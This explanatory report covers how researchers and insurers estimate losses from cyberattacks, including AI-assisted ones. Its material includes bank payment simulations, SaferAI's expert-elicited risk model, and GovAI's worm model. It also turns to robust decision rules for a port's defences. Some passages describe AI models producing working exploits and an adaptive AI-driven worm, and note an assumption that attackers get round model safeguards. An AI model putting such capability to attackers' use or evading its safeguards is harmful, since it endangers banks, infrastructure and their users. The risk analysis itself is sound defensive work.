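Suppose a cyberattack leaves a bank able to receive money but unable to send any for a day. The bank normally pays a second bank $10 billion a day and receives $9 billion from it. The second bank still sends its $9 billion, receives nothing, and ends the day with $10 billion less than it expected. The attacked bank accumulates money that nobody can use. Eisenbach and colleagues count a bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day are well below their usual level. An impaired bank is not necessarily bankrupt, and it may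 be able to borrow the money it is missing.

On average the attack impaired 31% of the network. An earlier version of the study, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), put the share at 38% of bank assets but only 6% of banks, since the largest banks mainly pay one another. That version also tried several variations:

| Variation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker picks the worst date for the chosen bank | Impairment is 38% greater than for an attacker with no such knowledge |
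| The attack disables a service provider that several large and medium-sized banks share | 60% of banks, by assets, are impaired on average |
| Only banks with less than $10 billion in assets stop paying | On 9% of days, some group of them could impair one of the largest banks |
| The attack lasts five days | The total shortage grows from $122 billion to $1 trillion |

The third row shows that a bank's size can be a misleading measure of its importance. A hundred small banks might attract little attention from supervisors, yet all stop operating at the same time because they use the same software.

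Other banks could add to the damage by holding on to their money. In that case, payments worth more than 2.5 times a day's US output might not take place. In 2018 that would have been about $140 billion, or 5% of an average day's payments on Fedwire. The comparison with output makes the amount sound larger than it is, because banks send the same money back and forth many times. Most of those payments would be late rather than lost, but a late payment can still do harm if a firm needed the money for wages that evening.

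Loss of confidence is harder to simulate. In an ordinary bank run, customers hurry to withdraw before the money is gone. If an attack has shut down withdrawals, hurrying is pointless, which might calm a run at that bank. But customers of other banks may not know whether the same attack has reached theirs, and they can still withdraw. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that authorities could reduce this danger by naming the affected banks or certifying that key banks are unaffected. That works only if investigators can quickly tell which banks are affected, and intruders often stay hidden for months.

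The simulation assumes that the timing of the attack is unrelated to market conditions, except where the attacker knows the payment patterns. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025), by the same researchers, criticises this assumption in work on cyber risk. An attacker who wants to cause a crisis has good reason to wait until banks are already short of money.

### Why insurers' scenarios are not forecasts

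Insurers worry about shared software and payment systems because one event could bring claims from thousands of customers. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of a claim this year, the insurer expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the firms rely on the same program and claim together when it fails, the expected payment is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the insurer owes $1 billion, so it cannot set its reserves from the expected payment alone.

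Insurers therefore also write scenarios. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies described an attack on a major payments system that costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is an average across three versions of the attack, with costs ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

The $3.5 trillion figure is an estimate of the loss if the attack happens and the other assumptions hold, such as how long payments stop and how quickly trade recovers, though newspapers sometimes report such figures as predictions. The expected yearly loss is $35 billion if the chance of the attack is 1 in 100 a year, and $3.5 billion if it is 1 in 1,000. Too few attacks of this kind have happened to tell which chance is more accurate, and AI may be changing the odds.

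The range of losses is more useful than the average. If a version of the scenario with a longer stoppage costs seven times as much, then shortening the stoppage is worth a lot, whatever the chance of the attack. A finance ministry could use the scenario to compare a backup payment system with faster restoration of the existing one, but it could not use the $3.5 trillion figure to decide how much to spend on either. The figure also does not separate out the losses that AI would cause.

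Legal disputes can also change what an insurer pays. Some policies exclude attacks by states, so a discovery like the one in the JLR case, nearly a year after the attack, could affect a payout that a firm has already counted on.

### How financial authorities responded to AI in 2026

Finance ministries and central banks reacted to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its launch in April 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest American banks about the risks, according to press reports cited by Mosk. The governor of the Bank of England said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", and the bank said it was testing the risks AI posed to the financial system.

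These warnings were about what the model could do, and it had not caused any known loss at a bank. They made sense for banks in particular because banks run a lot of old software and buy much of what they use from the same suppliers, so one newly found flaw could expose several banks at once.

Supervisors had already begun to test banks without specifying how an attacker would get in. The European Central Bank's 2024 cyber stress test of 109 banks assumed that all preventive measures had failed and that the attack had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Banks had to show how they would respond and recover. Like CCE's assumptions, this one still holds now that AI can find flaws with little effort.

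Assumptions about how many banks fail together, and for how long, need more attention. A bank's plan to recover by borrowing from its competitors, or by hiring the same specialist firm they would, is good when only that bank is attacked. But if ten banks need those specialists on the same day, most will have to wait. The payments study suggests testing for the failure of a shared provider as well as a single bank, and for a stoppage of five days as well as one.

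Central banks can address part of this in the usual way, by lending to banks that are short of money. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the $1 trillion shortage on the fifth day would have been about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. But lending does not repair a bank's records. If nobody knows who owns what, authorities might have to close banks for a few days, suspend some of the rules on how much cash they hold, and rely on backup systems built beforehand. Eisenbach and colleagues argue that governments may have to provide these systems, because each bank would pay the full cost of its own backup while others received much of the benefit.

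The port can prepare for the same event on a smaller scale. The terminal company could open an account at a second bank that does not depend on the first bank's payment provider, and keep enough money there to cover a week's wages and fuel.

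## Estimating losses from AI-assisted attacks

How much the terminal company should spend on a second bank account or a spare crane controller depends partly on what attacks would otherwise cost it. Researchers who estimate such losses often multiply four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose three gangs each attack the port ten times a year, one attempt in fifty succeeds, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is 3 × 10 × 0.02 × $5 million = $3 million a year. If AI raised each of these four quantities by half, each change would be modest, but the expected loss would be about five times as large (1.5⁴).

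Nobody knows the four quantities exactly, so researchers give each one a probability distribution, which is a range of values with a probability attached to each. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. This is Monte Carlo simulation. Three draws for the port might look like this:

| Draw | Gangs | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage | Yearly loss |
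| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1% | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 2% | $5 million | $3 million |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 5% | $12 million | $60 million |

The middle result is $3 million, but the average is $21 million, because the third draw happened to combine high values of everything.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 study led by the research organisation SaferAI, applied this calculation to nine kinds of attack. To choose these, the researchers combined types of attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks common in the past and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI.

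| Attacker's level on RAND's scale | Attack | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Phishing, then altering an invoice | Small firms and regional banks |
| OC2 | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | Clinics, law firms, schools |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Small and medium-sized firms |
| OC3 | Flooding a website with traffic | Banks, shops, telecoms firms |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized firms |
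| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms |
| OC4 | Cutting off electricity | A regional power company |
| OC4 | Cutting off electricity | A power company serving several US states |
| OC5 | Espionage | A large weapons manufacturer |

The ransomware and electricity attacks each appear twice so that the researchers could see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger targets.

They first estimated the risk without AI. For each scenario, they chose the ATT&CK tactics the attacker needed and assumed that failure at any of them would end the attack. For ransomware against smaller firms, they gave the attacker a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running malicious code and a 70% chance of gaining more control over the computer. At those rates, 21% of attempts would get past all three steps, and 6.4% would get past all nine steps in the scenario.

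The loss estimate is based on the assumption that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average, because about 30% of victims pay it, at about $550,000 each.

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

As a check, the researchers calculated that each gang of ten criminals would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 a member before costs, which the researchers thought plausible. They needed such checks because attackers publish little about their failures and the published figures disagree. Estimates of the average ransom payment across firms of all sizes ranged from about $550,000 to $2.7 million.

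### From test scores to estimates of attacks

To account for AI, the researchers had to link how well a model does in tests to how much it would help a criminal. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding them.

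BountyBench has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so the researchers had a language model help rank 47 of its tasks from easiest to hardest. They then converted each AI system's results into a single position in the ranking. The best system at the time had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The researchers placed it at task 14 because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the total past 113. The experts were therefore judging a hypothetical system that could solve the 14 easiest tasks, while the real one had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

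SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make these judgements, and nine accepted. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay within that range. One scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms, had ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 judgements, in two rounds.

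Consulting human experts took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios. The researchers instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. On the one scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large, so the other eight results may be too low.

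The researchers put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which quantities depend on which. The benchmark score affects the number of attackers and attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Each round of the simulation drew all its values from the ranges of one randomly chosen expert, so that one expert's pessimistic estimate for one step was not combined with another's optimistic estimate for the next.

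### What the simulations found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowers an average that depends on a few very high values. At least part of the apparent fall therefore comes from how the model answered.

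These are the simulated experts' results for ransomware against smaller firms:

| AI available to attackers | 5% of results are below | Most common result | 5% of results are above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is the most common result of a simulation, while the earlier $102 million is a product of best guesses, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The width of the ranges is more informative. In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider them more suitable for comparing risks.

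The electricity scenarios describe severe attacks on two power companies. The smaller company has about 500,000 customers, and the attack leaves tens of thousands of them without power for hours or days. The larger one has 7 to 9 million customers, and the attackers disconnect about 30 substations at once, cutting 3 to 5 gigawatts of demand and leaving about a million customers without power. In the simulations, better AI led more additional attackers to target the larger company than the smaller one, but the number of successful attacks on the larger company rose less.

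The cost depends heavily on how long the power stays off. At an illustrative $10 of economic loss per undelivered kilowatt-hour, losing 4 gigawatts costs $960 million over one day and $9.6 billion over ten days. Estimates of extreme losses in the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* also vary tenfold with the assumptions about disruption and recovery.

The number of attackers willing to try is just as uncertain. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* notes that the strongest states may already be able to cause a $100 billion blackout, but fear of retaliation deters them outside a conflict. Making such an attack easier for them might therefore change little. The paper treats $10 billion in losses as a more useful threshold for triggering precautions, because attacks on that scale appear much easier to carry out.

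### Why the upper case now fits better

The AI models of October 2025 solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks they attempted and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. Results since then suggest that SaferAI's upper case, in which attackers have AI that can solve the hardest tasks, is closer to the situation in late 2026. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. Mythos also wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Newer models have since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network.

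None of these is a score on Cybench or BountyBench, but a model that can do such things should be able to solve most of the tasks in those benchmarks. The upper case may be too low, because a benchmark cannot measure progress beyond its hardest task.

### GovAI's model of AI-enabled worms

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another, so a single release can do damage around the world. Halstead and Righetti, of the non-profit research centre GovAI, estimated how much AI would add to the risk from worms that destroy or encrypt data. Their examples are NotPetya and WannaCry, both released in 2017.

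They argue that the hardest part of building such a worm is obtaining an "elite exploit". This must work without any action by the victim, run the attacker's code remotely, give at least administrator-level control and work on more than 10 million systems. The events of 2017 support this. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that had belonged to the US National Security Agency, and within two months other attackers had used them in both worms.

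Many people might release a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers.

For each class of attacker, the model multiplies capability (the chance that an attacker in the class could launch a worm) by willingness (the chance that at least one member of the class would want to). It then combines the classes:

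chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

where each p is one class's capability times its willingness. Multiplying the result by the damage gives the expected loss from the first big worm of the year.

Suppose there are only two classes of attacker and a worm would do $20 billion of damage. States have a 90% chance of being capable and a 5% chance of being willing, so their p, the chance of being both, is 4.5%. Lone hackers are almost certain to include someone willing, but have only a 1% chance of being capable, so their p is 1%. The chance of an attack is 1 − 0.955 × 0.99, or about 5.5%, and the expected loss is $1.1 billion. If AI raises the lone hackers' chance of being capable to 25%, the chance of an attack rises to 28% and the expected loss to $5.7 billion.

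The model wrongly treats thousands of hackers as if they all gained the ability together or not at all. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and AI makes 2,500 capable. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of wanting to release a worm this year, the chance that at least one capable hacker does so is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or 92%, rather than the model's 25%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers, which SaferAI's equation has, might have been better.

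Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, answered rounds of survey questions from July 2025 to January 2026. Each round had between 17 and 21 respondents. The main question was about a scenario in which an AI model lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months, and anyone can download that model without safeguards.

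| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, with no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same chance if AI provides elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage if AI provides elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

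Halstead and Righetti find the $15 billion and $10 billion estimates implausibly high, because an estimate based on past worms is about $1 billion a year. They put more weight on their own model, in which elite exploits from AI add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first big worm.

The respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030 or later, a forecast that now looks too slow. Anthropic has described a Mythos exploit that takes full control of a computer remotely, without any action by the victim. It works on FreeBSD, which has too few users to meet the fourth condition. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos, but without safeguards, would meet the condition in their survey.

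### When one event outweighs all the others

Worm damage is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare events account for most of the total. Suppose a country faces these losses:

| Event | Frequency | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attack | 100 a year | $1 million | $100 million |
| Large worm | 1-in-20 chance each year | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Extreme worm | 1-in-200 chance each year | $100 billion | $500 million |

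The expected loss is $1.1 billion a year. But 57% of decades would have neither a large worm nor an extreme one, and an analyst who averaged the losses over such a decade would get $100 million a year, one eleventh of the expected loss. A decade with one large worm would give the correct figure by luck, and a decade with one extreme worm would give $10.1 billion a year, about nine times the expected loss.

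If AI doubled the chance of each worm, the expected loss would rise to $2.1 billion a year. Nearly a third of decades would still pass without either worm, so the records might not reveal the change.

Real records are just as sparse. Since 2009, only two data-damaging worms have cost $1 billion or more: WannaCry at about $1 billion and NotPetya at about $10 billion. NotPetya accounts for about 90% of that total, and the average annual loss from such worms would have been zero if calculated at the start of 2017. An accidental off switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of either worm could have cost around $100 billion, which would have made the historical average about ten times as high.

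Asking people about extreme losses still leaves the expected loss uncertain, because it depends heavily on small probabilities that are hard to judge. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026, even without better AI. That adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected loss, while the 35% chance they gave to damage of $100 million to $1 billion adds at most $350 million. Few people can reliably tell a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-10,000 chance, but using one instead of the other can change the estimate by billions of dollars.

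SaferAI's researchers acknowledge a similar weakness in their study, which asked experts for ranges around an average rather than for the size and chance of the worst cases. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately and reporting the chance that losses exceed a given amount. In the example above, the country has about a 5.5% chance each year of a worm costing $10 billion or more. An insurer, or a finance ministry setting its reserves, would find that figure more useful than the $1.1 billion average.

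### Missing scenarios and linked steps

A scenario that nobody models adds nothing to the total. SaferAI's list of possible targets included transport and emergency services, but none of the nine scenarios involves an attack on them, so the estimate excludes damage to the port's cranes. The study counts only money, so it also excludes military harm that is hard to price, such as a brigade sailing late. An entirely new type of attack is even harder to include because there are no past attacks to provide a baseline for AI's effect.

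GovAI's model leaves out worms that rewrite themselves after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 preprint, described an AI-driven worm that adapts as it spreads. Its developers informed the Canadian government and limited the detail they published. Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security non-profit, told Fortune (*A new AI-powered computer worm*, 2026) that the result was "bigger than Mythos" because a freely downloadable model could keep looking for bugs until it found some. A worm that can use a different flaw on each computer might not need an elite exploit, so the bottleneck GovAI assumes may hold only for worms that don't adapt.

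As with layers of defence, multiplying the average chances of success at each step gives the wrong answer if the steps depend on one another. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of all firms are careless, and an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step against them. The other half are careful, and the chance is 10%. The average chance per step is 50%, so multiplying across five steps gives about 3%. If the steps are independent within each firm, the attack actually succeeds against about 30% of firms, nearly all of them careless.

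| Method | Estimated chance of completing all five steps |
| --- | --- |
| Use the 50% average for every step | 3% |
| Allow only for success at the step before | 23% |
| Allow for success at all earlier steps | 30% |

The last figure is correct, because an attacker who has passed four steps is almost certainly inside a careless firm. SaferAI asked experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. Experts will answer correctly if they remember that the attacker must have passed all the earlier steps, but an expert who considers only the latest step will get 23%.

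Neither calculation allows for everything defenders might do. SaferAI's leaves out new defences and assumes that attackers can get round a model's safeguards, although its researchers suggest adding a term for the probability that attackers succeed. Halstead and Righetti estimate the added risk without counting any benefit to defenders, but separately discuss how it might change over time. They expect the risk to rise for the first two weeks to three months after a more capable model is released, while users are still installing patches. After 6 to 12 months, software that its makers have checked with AI could begin to replace older versions and reduce the risk, so a yearly average would hide both the rise and the fall.

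### What explicit numbers are good for

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) argues that nobody can check the claim that AI "significantly" increases the risk, which a planner might prefer to a numerical estimate because there are so many ways to get the number wrong. If modellers instead predict a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, they have to explain why.

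Asking experts for numbers also shows where they disagree. SaferAI's experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, perhaps partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. But their discussion showed that they also disagreed about what keeps new ransomware gangs out. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs by doing the technical work. Others thought skill was not the main obstacle, because newcomers need a reputation and an established group willing to work with them. One such group, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Researchers could test these views by checking whether gangs without an established partner become more common as AI improves.

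The port could use the same approach. Suppose one manager puts the yearly loss from ransomware at $3 million and another puts it at $30 million. When they compare their four numbers, they agree on the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the chance of success. But one expects a successful attack to cost $5 million and the other $50 million, because they disagree about how long the terminal would take to restore its cargo software. They could test this by restoring the software from a backup on a spare computer and timing the work.

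## Choosing defences when probabilities are unknown

The port can settle an argument about recovery costs by timing a restoration, but it has no such test for how many undiscovered flaws its systems contain or how soon its enemies will have AI that can find them. It still has to set next year's budget. This is deep uncertainty, which *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) defines to include disagreement about how to value the outcomes, as well as about models and probabilities. People can still disagree about value after experts have agreed on the models and probabilities. In a crisis, for example, the army would pay more than the terminal company to keep the cranes working.

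### Three rules and one table

Suppose the port can afford one of three measures, all at the same price. These invented figures are its losses over the next five years, in millions of dollars:

| Measure | Few flaws | Many flaws | Many flaws, with cascades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster patching | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Segmentation (dividing the network into sealed sections) | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Manual fallback (equipment and training to work by hand) | 30 | 32 | 35 |

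Patching works well if there are few flaws to patch. Manual fallback prevents no break-ins, so losses are higher in the first column, but they hardly rise as the software gets worse.

To find the expected loss, the port needs a probability for each column. If it doesn't know how likely any of them is and gives each a probability of one third, the average losses are 53.3 for patching, 35 for segmentation and 32.3 for manual fallback, so it chooses manual fallback.

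Minimax loss needs no probabilities. The port compares the worst loss under each measure (90, 50 and 35) and picks the measure with the smallest, which is again manual fallback. The method does require a list of futures that includes the worst one the port should plan for.

Minimax regret uses the same table but compares measures by their regret. A measure's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best measure in the same column, which is how much the port could have saved with hindsight.

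| Measure | Few flaws | Many flaws | Many flaws, with cascades | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster patching | 0 | 28 | 55 | 55 |
| Segmentation | 10 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Manual fallback | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The smallest of the largest regrets is 15, so the port chooses segmentation.

Each rule suits planners with different worries. Minimax loss suits a terminal company that would go bankrupt if it lost more than $40 million. Minimax regret suits an official who will have to defend the choice later and would be blamed for an unnecessary expense as well as for a disaster. Expected loss suits a government with a hundred ports, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out across them unless they all run the same software.

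Worst-case rules can waste money. If the port were 95% sure that it had few flaws, and thought the other two columns equally likely, its expected loss would be about $13 million with patching and $30 million with manual fallback. Under minimax loss, it would still choose manual fallback. A company that could not survive the $90 million loss might accept the higher expected loss, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. A government usually has less reason to accept it.

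Minimax loss also treats the number of flaws as if an enemy had chosen it. Attackers choose which flaw to use but not how many exist, so it is more reasonable to assume the worst about their choice than about the number of flaws.

Under the regret rule, removing one measure can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the software supplier says it cannot deliver patches any faster, so the port removes patching from its list. The best remaining result with few flaws is now 20 instead of 10, so the largest regret for manual fallback falls from 20 to 10. Segmentation stays at 15. The rule now implies that the port should switch from segmentation to manual fallback, although the port has learned nothing new about either measure. Planners should therefore list only measures they would seriously consider, and check whether removing one changes the answer.

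### Robust decision making

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents robust decision making as an alternative to planning for one best-estimate future. Analysts run a proposed plan through many plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes this as using computers to stress-test plans instead of to improve predictions. The inputs are a set of plans, a model that calculates how each one performs, a goal, and a range for every uncertain factor.

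A small version for the port asks how likely "few flaws" would have to be for each measure to have the lowest expected loss. If the other two columns are equally likely, the answer is:

- above 76%, faster patching
- between 47% and 76%, segmentation
- below 47%, manual fallback

Two managers who put the chance at 50% and 70% can therefore stop arguing and buy segmentation.

Sriver and colleagues worked through a real case with staff at the Port of Los Angeles. The port was considering whether to protect a container terminal against extreme sea-level rise at its next major upgrade. They assumed that protection would add 1% to the cost of the upgrade. Without it, frequent flooding might force the port to rebuild the terminal early. The analysis went as follows:

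1. They separated the factors they could describe with reasonable confidence from five that were deeply uncertain, such as the terminal's lifetime and the speed of any sudden rise in sea level.
2. They drew 500 combinations of the five factors. Protection failed to pay for itself in 327 and paid in 173, in a few cases saving up to 20 times its cost.
3. They looked for conditions that marked out the 173. The best description was a rapid rise starting soon, a terminal that stayed in use for more than 50 years, and larger storm surges. Protection paid in 109 of the 113 cases that met all three conditions.
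4. They calculated that protection would be worthwhile if this combination had at least a 7% chance of happening.
5. Only then did they turn to the evidence on likelihood. Two sets of projections gave the first condition a 14% to 16% chance. To reach 7% overall, each of the other two would need a chance of about 67%, which looked too high.

Sriver and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably leave this terminal unprotected. A conventional analysis, with a probability distribution for nearly every factor, gave the same advice. The port therefore needed to know little about probabilities to make this choice, but the case does not show that robust decision making leads to better choices.

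Sorting the factors is also a judgement. Treating a deeply uncertain factor as well understood can produce a plan that fails in futures nobody examined, while the opposite mistake only adds computing. A planner who is unsure how to classify the number of undiscovered flaws should therefore treat it as deeply uncertain. A cyber version also needs futures in which attackers have changed their methods, because attackers, unlike the sea, react to defences.

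Critics can object that choosing the scenarios brings probability judgements back in. Sriver and colleagues' 7% figure depends on giving equal weight to every case within a group, and they say the threshold would be higher if the most extreme futures were less likely than the rest. Equal weighting is also sensitive to how the fictional port's table is drawn. If someone splits "few flaws" into "few, mostly in the cargo software" and "few, mostly in the crane controls", with the same losses in both, equal weighting over four columns gives 31.25 for segmentation and 31.75 for manual fallback, which changes the choice. The minimax loss and minimax regret choices stay the same after the split, but adding one disaster column could change either, and deciding whether a disaster is plausible enough to include is a judgement about probability.

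Defenders can answer that this judgement is easier to make and easier to see, because the port only has to judge whether a chance is above or below a threshold. That helps a lot if the evidence falls clearly on one side, but very little if the threshold is 47% and the managers' estimates run from 40% to 55%.

### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for planners who have an estimate but do not trust it. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes the central question as how wrong the data and models can be before a plan no longer gives an adequate result. The planner supplies a best estimate, a limit on acceptable losses and a way of measuring error, then chooses the defence that tolerates the largest error while keeping losses within the limit.

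Suppose the port's best estimate is a 20% chance of many flaws, including a 10% chance of many flaws with cascades. Suppose also that the largest expected loss it can accept is $30 million.

| Measure | Expected loss at the estimate | Chance of many flaws at which the loss reaches $30 million | Error tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster patching | $23.0 million | 31% | 54% |
| Segmentation | $24.5 million | 44% | 122% |
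| Manual fallback | $30.7 million | Already above the limit | None |

Patching has the lowest expected loss, but segmentation's expected loss is only $1.5 million higher, and it tolerates more than twice as much error in the estimated chance of many flaws. The choice depends heavily on the loss limit. At $23 million, only patching qualifies, with no room for error. At $35 million, manual fallback stays within the limit whatever the chance of many flaws.

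In *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2007) used the theory to set an imaginary country's defence budget. They assumed estimates of the chance of an attack within a decade and the damage it would do, then calculated how much the country should spend to tolerate errors in both.

| Error tolerated | Spending if an attack could destroy at most half of GDP | Spending if it could destroy all of GDP |
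| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5% of GDP | 7.4% of GDP |
| 100% | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| 200% | 18.6% | 40.8% |
| 300% | 26.3% | 48.1% |

More tolerance also shifted spending towards large conventional forces, because Ben-Gad and colleagues assume that high-technology forces do better on average but are more likely to fail catastrophically. They suggest that this could help explain why military planners are often conservative. Robustness can also be expensive. The last figure is close to the half of GDP that Britain spent on fighting the Second World War, by the estimate they cite.

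Info-gap's main critic is Moshe Sniedovich. His *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) calls it incautious to measure robustness to severe uncertainty by how far conditions can move from a single estimate before a plan fails. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that the method is a simple case of maximin, the rule behind the port's minimax loss, and that it tests plans only near the estimate.

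The port's example bears out the worry about the starting point, because a more optimistic estimate makes the same plan look more robust. Segmentation breaches the limit once the chance of many flaws passes 44%, which is 122% above the port's estimate of 20%. If the port had started from 5%, segmentation would seem to tolerate an estimate that was nearly nine times too low.

Leaving an attack out of the estimate can be worse than misjudging its probability. Ben-Gad and colleagues measure error as a share of the estimate, so an unlisted attack keeps a probability of zero however much error they allow. The assumed maximum damage matters for the same reason, since any greater damage also keeps a probability of zero. Doubling that maximum nearly triples the spending needed to tolerate an error of 100%.

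*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, info-gap gives the same answer as a minimax rule applied to a set of probabilities whose size depends on the error allowed. Sniedovich, a critic who calls info-gap a form of worst-case analysis, therefore seems right about the mathematics. Ben-Haim rejects that description in a passage quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), and Ben-Gad and colleagues explain that there is no worst case because the possible error has no upper limit. A planner who sees results for many sizes of error can still decide how much robustness is worth having.

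The objection that the method depends on one estimate is harder to answer. The philosopher Jan Sprenger, quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), asks what justifies relying on a single estimate that may be highly biased. The port could repeat the calculation from several starting estimates, or it could ignore the percentage error and discuss whether the chance of many flaws could exceed 44%.

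### Uses in cyber security

Published uses of these rules in cyber security are mostly simulations. In *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, Zhang and Malacaria (2025) studied how to choose security controls without knowing exactly how well each one works. They generated random attack graphs, let each control's effectiveness vary by 50% either way, and assumed attackers would always take the easiest route.

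Minimax regret, with regret measured as a ratio, reduced average risk by 5.7% to 9.9% compared with a plan based on the middle of each range. A less familiar rule did slightly better overall, reducing it by 5.8% to 11.6%. This rule multiplies the attacker's chance of success across all the scenarios and picks the plan with the smallest product, so halving the risk counts equally in every scenario. The comparison somewhat favours this rule, because minimax regret is meant to limit the worst regret, not to lower average risk.

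A small example from the same study shows where the gains come from. At the middle estimates, two controls hold the attacker's chance of success to 65%. Adding a third control to back up the first makes no difference at these estimates, because the attacker would use another route, so the benchmark plan leaves it out even though the budget would cover it. Both robust rules include the backup, which lowers the attacker's chance from 78% to 45.5% if the first control turns out weaker than expected and the control on the other route stronger.

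Where the controls were placed made a much larger difference. In one set of graphs, the attacker had a 7% chance of success against the benchmark plan and a 42% chance against a plan that bought the strongest controls regardless of which routes they protected. The port would probably gain more from mapping its network than from refining its decision rule.

*Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) found that a few controls prevented most of the damage even when the inputs were uncertain. If that holds at the port, it can buy those controls first and debate probabilities only when deciding how to spend the rest of the budget. For US government IT supply chains, Zheng and Albert (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Mitigating Risks in Cyber Supply Chains*, adapted a method that picks measures for their average performance so that it also guards against bad cases. Karangelos and Wehenkel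 (2025), in *Electric power system security*, assume that a skilled attacker may get past any of a power grid's cyber defences, and they choose physical and cyber measures together.

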